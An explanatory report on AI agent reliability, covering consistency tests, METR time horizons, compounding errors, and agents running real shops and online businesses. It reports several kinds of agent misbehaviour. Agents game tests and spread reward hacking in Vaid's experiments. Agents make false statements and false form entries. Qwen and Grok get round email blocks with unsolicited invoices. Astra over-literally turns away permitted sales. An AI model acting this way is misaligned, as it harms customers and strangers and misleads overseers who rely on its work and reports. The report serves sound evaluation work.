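Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o reword each task to resemble what people actually type, with abbreviations, typing errors and unfinished sentences. On GAIA, the agents' prompt robustness ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, and even the four most accurate agents scored between 0.77 and 0.96. The agent that scored 0.77 normally succeeds on 68.5% of tasks, so rewording alone lowered its success rate to about 53%.

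Tool faults caused much less trouble. All but one of the 15 agents have a fault robustness of at least 0.95 on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues set 20% of tool calls to fail, mostly with timeouts and server errors, but the test was milder than that rate suggests. The code printed in their paper retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees the fault, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. Only 10.5% of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) therefore reach the agent, which is about 2% of all calls. An agent that makes ten calls per task would meet a fault on about one task in five.

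Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, found almost the opposite pattern, with changes to tools and formats doing far more damage than reworded instructions. They tested two agents, one with GPT-5-mini and one with Kimi-K2, on software repairs, data processing and function calls. When they reworded the instructions, both runs succeeded or both failed in 75% to 90% of pairs. In one test of changed tools, Kimi-K2's success rate fell to 25% when it had to fetch the description of a software fault from an issue tracker instead of reading it in its instructions. In another test, its success rate fell to 0.1% when it had to write function calls in the data format XML instead of the equally common JSON, because it produced XML with missing brackets and mismatched tags.

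The two studies can both be right, because they made different changes. Rabanser and colleagues renamed fields and changed "14:00" to "2:00 PM", and their software translated renamed fields back before it ran the agent's calls. Raj and colleagues changed where the agent had to look for information and what format it had to write. A robustness score measures how well an agent handles the changes the tester tried. If the airline's agent copes with new date formats, that is only weak evidence of how it will behave when the booking system switches to XML.

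Testers also need to make sure that a reworded task still means the same thing. Raj and colleagues produced some of their variants by translating instructions into another language and back, which in one case changed "unexpected states" to "improbable states". The agent solved the original task but failed the reworded one, and it's hard to tell whether the wording, the changed meaning or chance caused the failure.

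### Statistical tests of consistency

Raj and colleagues propose a formal test of whether an agent is consistent. For each task, the tester runs the original and several variants, compares every pair of results and gives each pair a similarity from 0 to 1. The average similarity is Ū. With M tasks and a standard deviation of σ̂ between tasks, the test statistic is

T = √M × (Ū − 1) ÷ σ̂

A value below −1.645 leads the tester to reject perfect consistency at the 5% level.

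Suppose the airline tests the agent on 100 requests, each worded in four ways, which gives six pairs of wordings per request. On 90 requests, the agent reaches the same result for all four wordings. On the other ten, one wording leads to a different result, so three of the six pairs agree. The mean agreement Ū is then 0.95, the standard deviation σ̂ is 0.151 and the test statistic T is −3.3, so the airline rejects the hypothesis that the agent is perfectly consistent.

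A single disagreement is enough to show that the agent isn't perfectly consistent, without any statistics. If there are no disagreements, σ̂ is zero and the formula is undefined. The airline wants to know how inconsistent the agent is, and the confidence interval that Raj and colleagues also provide is more useful for that. Here the interval runs from 0.92 to 0.98.

Their second test compares sequences of actions, and it does answer a question that simple counting can't. An agent's actions vary between identical runs anyway, so a tester who rewords a request and sees new behaviour can't tell whether the wording caused it. Raj and colleagues run both versions several times and calculate

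average similarity among original runs + average similarity among changed runs − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

If the change has no effect, the expected result is zero, however erratic the agent is. If runs within each group have a similarity of 0.8 and runs from different groups have a similarity of 0.6, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − (2 × 0.6) = 0.4. The airline could run this comparison whenever its supplier updates the model, without deciding which answers are correct.

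### Confidence as a warning of failure

An inconsistent agent would be easier to manage if its confidence ratings showed which requests to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration, or how closely an agent's confidence matches its actual success rate, has improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination, or how well the ratings distinguish successes from failures, has generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA. The most accurate agent on GAIA can estimate how often it succeeds, but it has the lowest discrimination score of all, 0.57, which means its ratings barely separate its successes from its failures.

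GPT-5.5's discrimination on the airline tasks is better, at 0.720. This means that if one success and one failure are picked at random, there is a 72% chance that the success has the higher rating. In the other 28% of cases, the failure is rated the same or higher. Rabanser and colleagues are more negative in their chart captions than in their main text. In the captions, they say that all agents are severely overconfident on these tasks and that most models' ratings carry no information about correctness.

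The ratings came after the agent had finished, when the airline's refund had already gone out. To stop a wrong payment, the airline would have to ask for a rating before the agent calls the refund tool, and ratings given that early might not be as good.

### Wrong charges and refunds

On the airline tasks, GPT-4o checked each transcript for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks and cases where a customer persuaded the agent to break policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach for all models. Newer models broke far fewer rules overall. The published scores are consistent with 50 breaches in 78 conversations for Claude 3 Haiku and five for GPT-5.5.

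GPT-5.5's safety score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.600 = 0.962, where 0.600 is the average severity of its five breaches. A medium breach counts for 0.5, so at least one of the five must have been in the top category. Rabanser and colleagues also convert severities leniently. The instructions to GPT-4o place exposure of personal data at 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale and label it "high", but the conversion counts scores in that range as medium. An airline might well judge such breaches more strictly. GPT-5.5 solved many more tasks than GPT-5.2, but its safety score is slightly lower than GPT-5.2's 0.968.

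### Weak points in the study

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, which cover a narrow range of commercial work, and only one scaffold for each. Their audit of the GAIA scaffold shows how much a scaffold can affect results. The agent had failed on every task with an Excel file because one software component was missing, but a reader of the earlier scores would have attributed those failures to the model.

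The audit also found three ways for agents to reach the GAIA answers or learn that they were taking the test. The correct answer was in a file in a folder that the agent could open. The names of other folders revealed the name of the benchmark. Because many tasks need web access, some agents went straight to websites that host the answers. The group closed all three routes and published new results. Such leaks can distort measurements of consistency as well as accuracy, since an agent that looks up the answer will tend to get the same result each time.

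The original formula for outcome consistency was also wrong. It gave zero to any task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded in four of five runs scored the same as one that succeeded in three. The corrected formula gives these results 0.36 and 0.04. The old scores were in effect the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. In an earlier table of 13 agents, Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the old scores range from 0.31 to 0.77, or from 8 to 20 of the 26 tasks. Published figures are comparable only if they use the same formula.

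An AI judge adds variation of its own. When a model marked the same transcripts three times in *MM-ToolSandBox*, the success rate had a standard deviation of 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6. These differences are small, but repetition can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time. The accuracy scores in the Princeton study avoid this problem because software compares the final answer or database with the correct one, but the study's safety scores don't avoid it.

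A public review on PREreview questions the overall reliability score because a bank and a research assistant would weight the twelve measures differently, and because measures that rise and fall together may count the same quality twice. The individual scores are therefore more useful to a buyer than the overall score. However, the group chose its measures before it ran the experiments, so it could not have picked them to suit its conclusion.

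Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the supplier allowed it, which may also have made some of the agents look more consistent. They warn that companies that use a higher temperature to get better results may see less consistency.

### Could better models make reliability a non-issue?

Rabanser and colleagues reject, for present agents, the argument that a company might learn nothing new from measuring reliability if models become accurate enough. They call it "practically vacuous" and expect researchers to keep designing harder benchmarks, so that accuracy on the latest tests will stay well below 100%.

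The formula for outcome consistency shows how much force the objection has. An agent with average accuracy a cannot score below (2a − 1)². At 80% accuracy, its outcome consistency can lie anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so a company learns a lot by measuring it. At 90% the minimum is 0.64, and at 99% it is 0.96. So for a company whose agent really does succeed on 99% of its requests, the difference between agents A and B almost disappears from this score.

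At 500 requests a day, one failure in a hundred still gives the airline five failures a day, and neither accuracy nor consistency limits how much each one costs. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say in *New Paper*, an essay about their study, that reliability stops mattering for high-stakes autonomous work once accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%. For the airline, this would mean one failure every two days at the lower figure and one every 200 days at the higher.

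They doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach this level, though they acknowledge that agents would be fully reliable within three years if the trend in their scores continued in a straight line. They expect progress to slow instead, because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before. They offer this as a judgement and have no measurements to support it.

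The newest models in the study came out in April and May 2026. Stronger ones have followed, but there is little evidence on how consistent they are. The AI data company Toloka reports in *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* that GPT-5.6 did worse than GPT-5.5 on the company's private tests, succeeding less often and repeating its successes less reliably. Toloka used the same tasks and settings for both models but tested them at different times, so it could not rule out changes on the supplier's side.

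## How do errors add up over long tasks and between agents?

An agent that rarely goes wrong on any one step can still fail most long tasks. Suppose the airline's agent needs 100 steps to rebook a school group, and at each step it has a 1% chance of making an error that it never repairs. Its chance of avoiding such an error at every step, and so finishing correctly, is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

This figure is too pessimistic if the 1% counts every error the agent makes, because agents notice and repair some of them. If the agent corrects nine errors in ten, the rate of unrepaired errors falls to 0.1% and it completes 90% of such tasks. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, reported in its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), that models had become markedly better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating the same failed action, based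 on a reading of failed runs.

The calculation is too optimistic if one error makes others more likely. An agent that misreads the number of pupils at step 5 works with the wrong number for the remaining 95 steps. Errors can also spread from one job to the next. If an agent handles 200 separate requests with a 1% error rate, it gets two wrong on average, but if every error spoiled all the later requests, it would get about 114 wrong. On jobs that last for weeks, such as running a shop, agents have lost track of their earlier decisions.

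### The half-life model

METR measures how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. It pays human experts to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and defines each task's length as the average time taken by those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours; the agent itself usually works several times faster.

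Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these results. For each minute that a person would need for the task, the agent has the same chance of failing, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. The 50% horizon, h, is then the agent's half-life, and its success rate on a task of length t is

success rate = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

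When a task is twice as long, the success rate is squared. To find the longest task on which the agent reaches a success rate p, one solves the formula for t:

t = h × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5)

For an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, h is 60 minutes. At 80% success, the ratio of logarithms is 0.322, which gives a task length of 19 minutes. At 99%, the ratio is 0.0145, which gives 52 seconds. Three 19-minute tasks take about an hour, and the chance of succeeding at all three is 0.8³, or 51%, which is close to the agent's 50% success rate on one-hour tasks.

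Ord judged, without a formal statistical comparison, that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. People in METR's data did better on long tasks than his model predicts. They succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing mistakes, though he noted that mixing skilled and less skilled people would produce the same pattern.

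### Curves with a falling risk

In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant risk. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts another researcher's analysis that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. It can be written as

success rate = 0.5^((t ÷ h)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life model. If k is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Estimates of k cluster around 0.6 for AI models, and the estimate for people is 0.37. METR uses a third curve, 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β), where β sets how steeply success declines.

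The table applies all three to an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour. With β = 1, the agent's 80% horizon is 15 minutes. METR measured the same 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

| | Constant risk | Falling risk (k = 0.6) | METR's curve (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% success | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Longest task at 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 36 seconds |
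| Success rate on a four-hour task | 6% | 20% | 20% |

The second and third curves match for four-hour tasks, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 12. Ord gives a factor of 20 for the curves fitted to METR's data, and the data don't show which curve is right. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. A company that needs 99% reliability therefore can't get a defensible task length from these curves.

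A fall in the average risk per step also doesn't show that an agent becomes safer the longer it runs. Suppose half of all tasks carry no risk and the other half carry a 2% risk of failure at every step. The average success rate is 57% on 100-step tasks and 51% on 200-step tasks. Someone who saw only these averages would think the danger had nearly passed after 100 steps, although the risk within each task never changed. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such a mixture can produce METR's curve whenever β is 1 or less. The same curve is also compatible with a risk that rises during every task.

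METR's repeated runs suggest that tasks do differ this much. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. With an even chance on each of these tasks, it would have succeeded in all six runs on fewer than 2% of them. A real fall in risk over time would give the airline a reason to let the agent keep running, but differences between tasks do not.

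### The same steps in a longer task

The half-life model also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this kind of assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each result feeds into the next calculation. He gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, 100 chains in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps, and ran each version eight times. The model got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. With a second model and chains of 48 and 96 steps, the gap was 31.5 percentage points.

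Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens (the short pieces into which a model divides text). The loss over the full task was far larger. Zhao's figures imply that at most 22% of runs were correct through all 48 steps, whereas squaring the success rate on 24 steps would predict 76%.

When Zhao gave the model the correct value at step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to the level of the short chain. A company could divide a long job into short ones in the same way, if it checks the result at each break. Zhao tested two small models on written calculations without tools, so the size of the effect may be quite different for commercial agents. But the results show that a company can't safely calculate an agent's success on long tasks from its success on short ones.

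### Measured horizons at 50% and 80%

The most recent models with both horizons available date from November 2025 to April 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took the figures from METR's data file in October 2026. The last two columns show the 80% horizon that each model of risk predicts from the 50% horizon.

| Model | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | Predicted, constant risk | Predicted, k = 0.6 |
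|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 min | 95 min | 44 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 min | 114 min | 54 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 min | 232 min | 109 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 min | 124 min | 58 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 min | 110 min | 52 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 186 min | 336 min | 158 min |

The half-life model overestimates the 80% horizon for all six, and the falling-risk curve is closer in each case. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, whose shape affects the gap between them. However, OpenAI's internal figures also suggest a falling risk. Its agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Under the half-life model, doubling the length would square the success rate, reducing it to about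 21%.

The horizons are uncertain. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human times could move all horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would hardly change how fast they grow. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Between 2 and 30 minutes, a small change in the success rate a company requires can greatly change the length of task it can delegate.

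METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. Assuming a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the constant-risk model gives a 99% horizon of 35 minutes and the falling-risk curve gives two minutes. Agents remain weaker where success depends on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of them useful.

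Horizons appear to be much shorter on everyday company work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that 80% horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer than those for work inside OpenAI and Google. He inferred the benchmark-based horizons from a general index of AI capability, so that conversion may explain some of the gap. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that software can check.

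Cheating can make a time horizon almost meaningless. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in METR's tasks so often that its 50% horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those runs. The horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted them as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Metavert reports that METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

### How cheating spreads between agents

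Companies increasingly run groups of agents that read and build on each other's work. If five agents handle a request in turn and each has a 2% chance of an unrepaired error, about 90% of requests come out right. This assumes that each agent's error rate doesn't depend on what the others do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how badly that assumption can fail.

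Vaid ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents using six commercial models, with designs and predictions fixed in advance. The total counts an agent once for every round it worked, and four-fifths of it comes from GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents had to write programs, but one of the tests for each program contained a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish. Cheating meant tailoring code to pass the faulty test.

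In most team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' programs, labelled "accepted" or "rejected". These results are for GPT-5.6 Luna, from several of the experiments:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
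| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected programs stayed in the record, where other agents could copy them. Vaid offers two explanations for the cheating, that agents treat the label as permission and that the record shows them a method that works. Permission alone had a large effect. Among agents that could not see a cheat, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 that did not read this.

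The cheating also carried over to new problems. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Vaid tested how far one agent's cheating could spread by building 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the final share to 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread also depends on the task.

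Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated when it could see an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cautions that this ranking may depend on the setting, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. A Google DeepMind study suggests that cheating can also start without being planted. The technology site tbreak reports that one of 100 agents working on mathematical problems found a flaw in the proof checker, and fake solutions spread through a shared library within half an hour, while other agents objected.

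### Why tests of single agents do not bound the group

Testing an agent alone measures its failure rate when it can't see other agents' work. In a group, that rate can also depend on the other agents' work, which changes as they make mistakes. If 16 agents share a record and each has the 7% cheating rate that Vaid measured for agents working alone, the chance that at least one cheats in the first round is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or 69%. If the record then labels the cheating agent's program accepted, about 94% of the agents that see it will cheat in the next round. If nobody cheated, about 4% will. The expected rate in the second round is therefore 0.69 × 94% + 0.31 × 4%, or about 66%, more than nine times the rate in the single-agent test.

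Copying also makes bad days much worse, even if the average stays the same. Suppose the airline divides its 500 daily requests among ten agents, and each mishandles 2%. If their mistakes are independent, they will make about ten a day and almost never 25. But if the agents share notes on how they settled earlier cases, all ten may copy one wrong refund. They could make 100 mistakes on one day in ten and none on the other nine, and the average would still be 2%. Having several agents vote on each answer would help little on the bad day, because they would tend to agree on the wrong answer.

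Anderson concludes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents that are safe individually are often not safe as a group. Vaid recommends that testers let agents see other agents' graded work, and that systems label work "accepted" only after it passes hidden tests. The airline would need to test its ten agents together, with the shared notes they will use, and include some notes that contain mistakes.

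## What has happened when agents ran real businesses?

Since early 2025, several organisations have let AI agents run small businesses with real money and customers. The agents did many individual tasks well, but most of the businesses lost money. The agents also made mistakes that nobody had thought to test for.

### An office shop run by Claude

Anthropic ran the best-documented trial, Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests the safety of AI systems. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent chose the stock and set the prices. It could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers on Slack and email Andon's staff, who restocked the shop and, without telling the agent, also acted as its wholesaler.

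The agent quickly found suppliers of unusual products and refused orders for sensitive items. But it lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent to run such a shop. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

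Customers also talked the agent into discounts. It offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. With the discount, an item bought for $8 and priced at $10 would sell for $7.50. After an employee pointed out the problem, the agent announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Someone who stopped testing the agent at the announcement would have concluded that it had corrected the mistake.

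On 31 March the agent invented a conversation with an Andon employee who did not exist. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know what triggered this episode or how the agent recovered, so it cannot predict when something similar might happen again.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It now had a customer database, a web browser, payment links that let it collect money before ordering, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The shop opened branches in New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare.

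Anthropic credits the checking procedure with one of the largest improvements, but the company changed the model, tools and instructions in overlapping steps, so the sales figures can't be used to work out how much each change contributed. Anthropic says it also helped that the employees buying from the agent had begun to tire of pressing it for deals. Fewer such requests would have improved the results even if the agent had stayed the same.

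A supervising agent was less useful. Anthropic gave the shopkeeper an AI "CEO", which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But the supervisor approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled that of store credits. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of the supervisor. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses, so the supervisor often approved what it should have stopped.

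The agents remained easy to mislead. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire them as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the supervising agent's name, employees persuaded the shopkeeper that one of them had become the company's actual chief executive, and the organisers had to take back control. A tester could now write a test for each of these cases, but only because somebody at Anthropic happened to try them.

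### A shop with a lease and staff

Andon Labs then gave agents larger businesses to run. In San Francisco it signed a three-year lease and gave an agent that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 a budget of $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. The agent chose the stock and set prices and opening hours. Fortune (2026) reports that it also hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs with guaranteed pay.

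Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that about $62,000 of the budget remained after about four months. The shop had sold 800 products for about $25,000, but the AI computing alone had cost about $26,000, so the shop would have lost money even if it had paid nothing for stock, wages and rent.

Some of the agent's decisions would have done more damage if the staff had followed them. Its original plan was to have no price tags, so customers would have had to phone it to ask what anything cost, but the employees ignored this and labelled the goods. The shop's results therefore reflect the employees' judgement as well as the agent's, and a company might do worse if no employees overruled its agent's bad decisions.

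Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, describes a failure that went undetected for months. The agent had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts, and the agent responded only with warnings and extra training. Eventually Andon's staff told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still suitable. It then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon reviewed and carried out.

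The policy was in the agent's memory all along. The agent might have passed a test that gave it the policy and the same attendance record to judge. The airline's agent could fail in the same way if it promised a teacher a refund on Monday, saved the promise in its notes and did not check them when she wrote again on Thursday.

### The Stockholm café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini. Human baristas made the coffee, and Mona handled most of the other work. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona had a budget of $21,000 and instructions to run the café at a profit. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating.

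Routine ordering went much worse. The agent bought 6,000 napkins, and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon's account of the agent ordering 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook the eggs, the agent suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

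A member of Andon's staff blamed the unnecessary orders on the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Once an old order no longer fitted in the window, the agent had no record of it in view and could order the same thing again. This kind of failure appears only after an agent has been running for a while, so a short test would miss it.

By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700, and PBS reported that less than $5,000 of the budget remained. Press accounts conflicted. Landymore's headline described the agent as driving the café out of business, and three days later PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Early figures are hard to interpret because spending includes the one-off costs of opening, and some of the first customers probably came out of curiosity. Andon's staff hoped the early losses came from setting up.

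Start-up costs are now a weaker explanation for the café's lack of profit. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

### Changing the model in a running business

In its first two months, under Gemini 3.1 Pro, the café spent about $15,000 with suppliers and sold about $9,000 of food and drink. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* gives the loss as $6,000, which matches the difference. Andon Labs then switched the agent to GPT-5.5, which created the opposite ordering problem by halting reorders.

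For a company that wants to bound an agent's performance, the reversal matters more than the size of either mistake. After two months of records under Gemini, the company would have had reason to limit the size of orders. That limit would not have prevented GPT-5.5's mistake, because an agent that orders nothing never exceeds it. Switching models created a new deployment, which the café's record of past failures did not describe.

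The same could happen at the airline without anyone noticing. Suppose its agent wrongly pays ten refunds a day, and after a model update it wrongly refuses ten instead. At 500 requests a day, the failure rate stays at 2%. But the refund bill falls, so a finance department that watches only for overspending would think the agent had improved.

GPT-5.5 also inherited the café's stock, supplier accounts and staff, who had learned to work around Gemini's mistakes. A café with thousands of spare napkins has good reason to stop ordering them, but the surplus may also lead a model to order too little of other items. Andon Labs switched models only once, in one café, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from GPT-5.5 and how much from the situation it inherited. To separate the two, Andon would have had to run both models from the same starting point.

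### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

MMM-Bench ("Make Me a Million-Bench"), whose results Andon Labs published in December 2026, came closer to a fair comparison. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses of their own choice. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a payment system, a web browser and email, and that its agent could start other agents to help. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

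All 15 businesses lost money. The loss figures in the table come from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, and the revenue figures come from Faisal. Spending is revenue plus loss.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Revenue | $698 | $0 | $128 |
| Average spending per business | $342 | $89 | $282 |
| Average loss per business | $203 | $89 | $256 |
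| Smallest loss | $95 | $18 | $130 |
| Largest loss | $503 | $254 | $311 |

These figures leave out the cost of running the models, so the true losses were larger.

GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing, but it came first because it spent little and the ranking counted only profit. All three models lost money, so an agent that left its $1,000 untouched for 77 hours would have beaten them. A small loss is useful if a company mainly wants to limit the damage an agent can do, but it is little evidence of whether the agent can run a business.

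Claude Fable 5.2 came closest to running a real business. All its sales came through Google ads, and 1.7% of people who clicked on one bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640. Claude's five businesses spent $1,711 in total, so they would have nearly broken even, not counting the cost of filling the extra orders.

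Businesses run by the same model had very different results. Claude's largest loss was more than five times its smallest, and Astra's largest was 14 times its smallest, although none of Astra's businesses sold anything. Claude's service for printing funeral programmes had the highest revenue of all 15 businesses, $338, and also the largest loss, $503, so it must have spent $841 of its $1,000 in just over three days. Claude's service for builders who need energy-code reports took in almost as much, $316, but lost only $134. Part of this spread arose because the agents chose different products and markets. A company that knew only Claude's average loss of $203 would be badly prepared for a loss of $503.

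The three models also interpreted the same rules differently. Astra took the 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it asked for human help 21 times in a trial that allowed none. Gemini 4 Neon got through such obstacles on its own, but it twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, and it promised customers things it did not yet have. Claude refused to enter a false birth date.

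### Agents told only to make money

Bottleneck Labs, another company that experiments with agents, gave them far fewer rules. In its first trial, GPT-5.6 Sol took over an existing iPhone app for 24 hours with $350 and was told to grow the business as much as possible. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* reports that the agent made some sound changes to the app's code but could not get past the checks websites use to block bots. It then paid $99.50 for 50 people to test the app, which would raise the number of users, and set up the offer so that the testers had a reason to buy the product. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned nothing.

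The agent's cash fell from $350 to $250.50, all of it spent on the test campaign. Bottleneck Labs put the loss at $447 in its headline, which is more than the agent had to spend, so it must include other costs. Differences like this make it hard to compare losses between trials.

The second trial harmed more people outside the business. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents, each on a different model, with $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They sent 2,797 emails, and their only income was $5 that one agent paid itself. Bottleneck Labs spent about $2,800 running the models, compared with the $360 that the agents spent on their businesses.

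Qwen 3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, offered to check programmers' publicly available code. When its email provider stopped it from sending more messages, it bought a subscription to a second service, which also blocked it. It then used the payment company Stripe, which emails customers when a business issues them an invoice. The agent sent 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, to people who had ordered nothing. Its written reasoning shows that it considered whether this was too aggressive and decided that it was a legitimate way to sell. Grok 4.5 also used invoices to get around its email limit, sending $81 worth. Grok had already sent so many messages to job seekers that one of them started a public discussion to ask who else was getting them.

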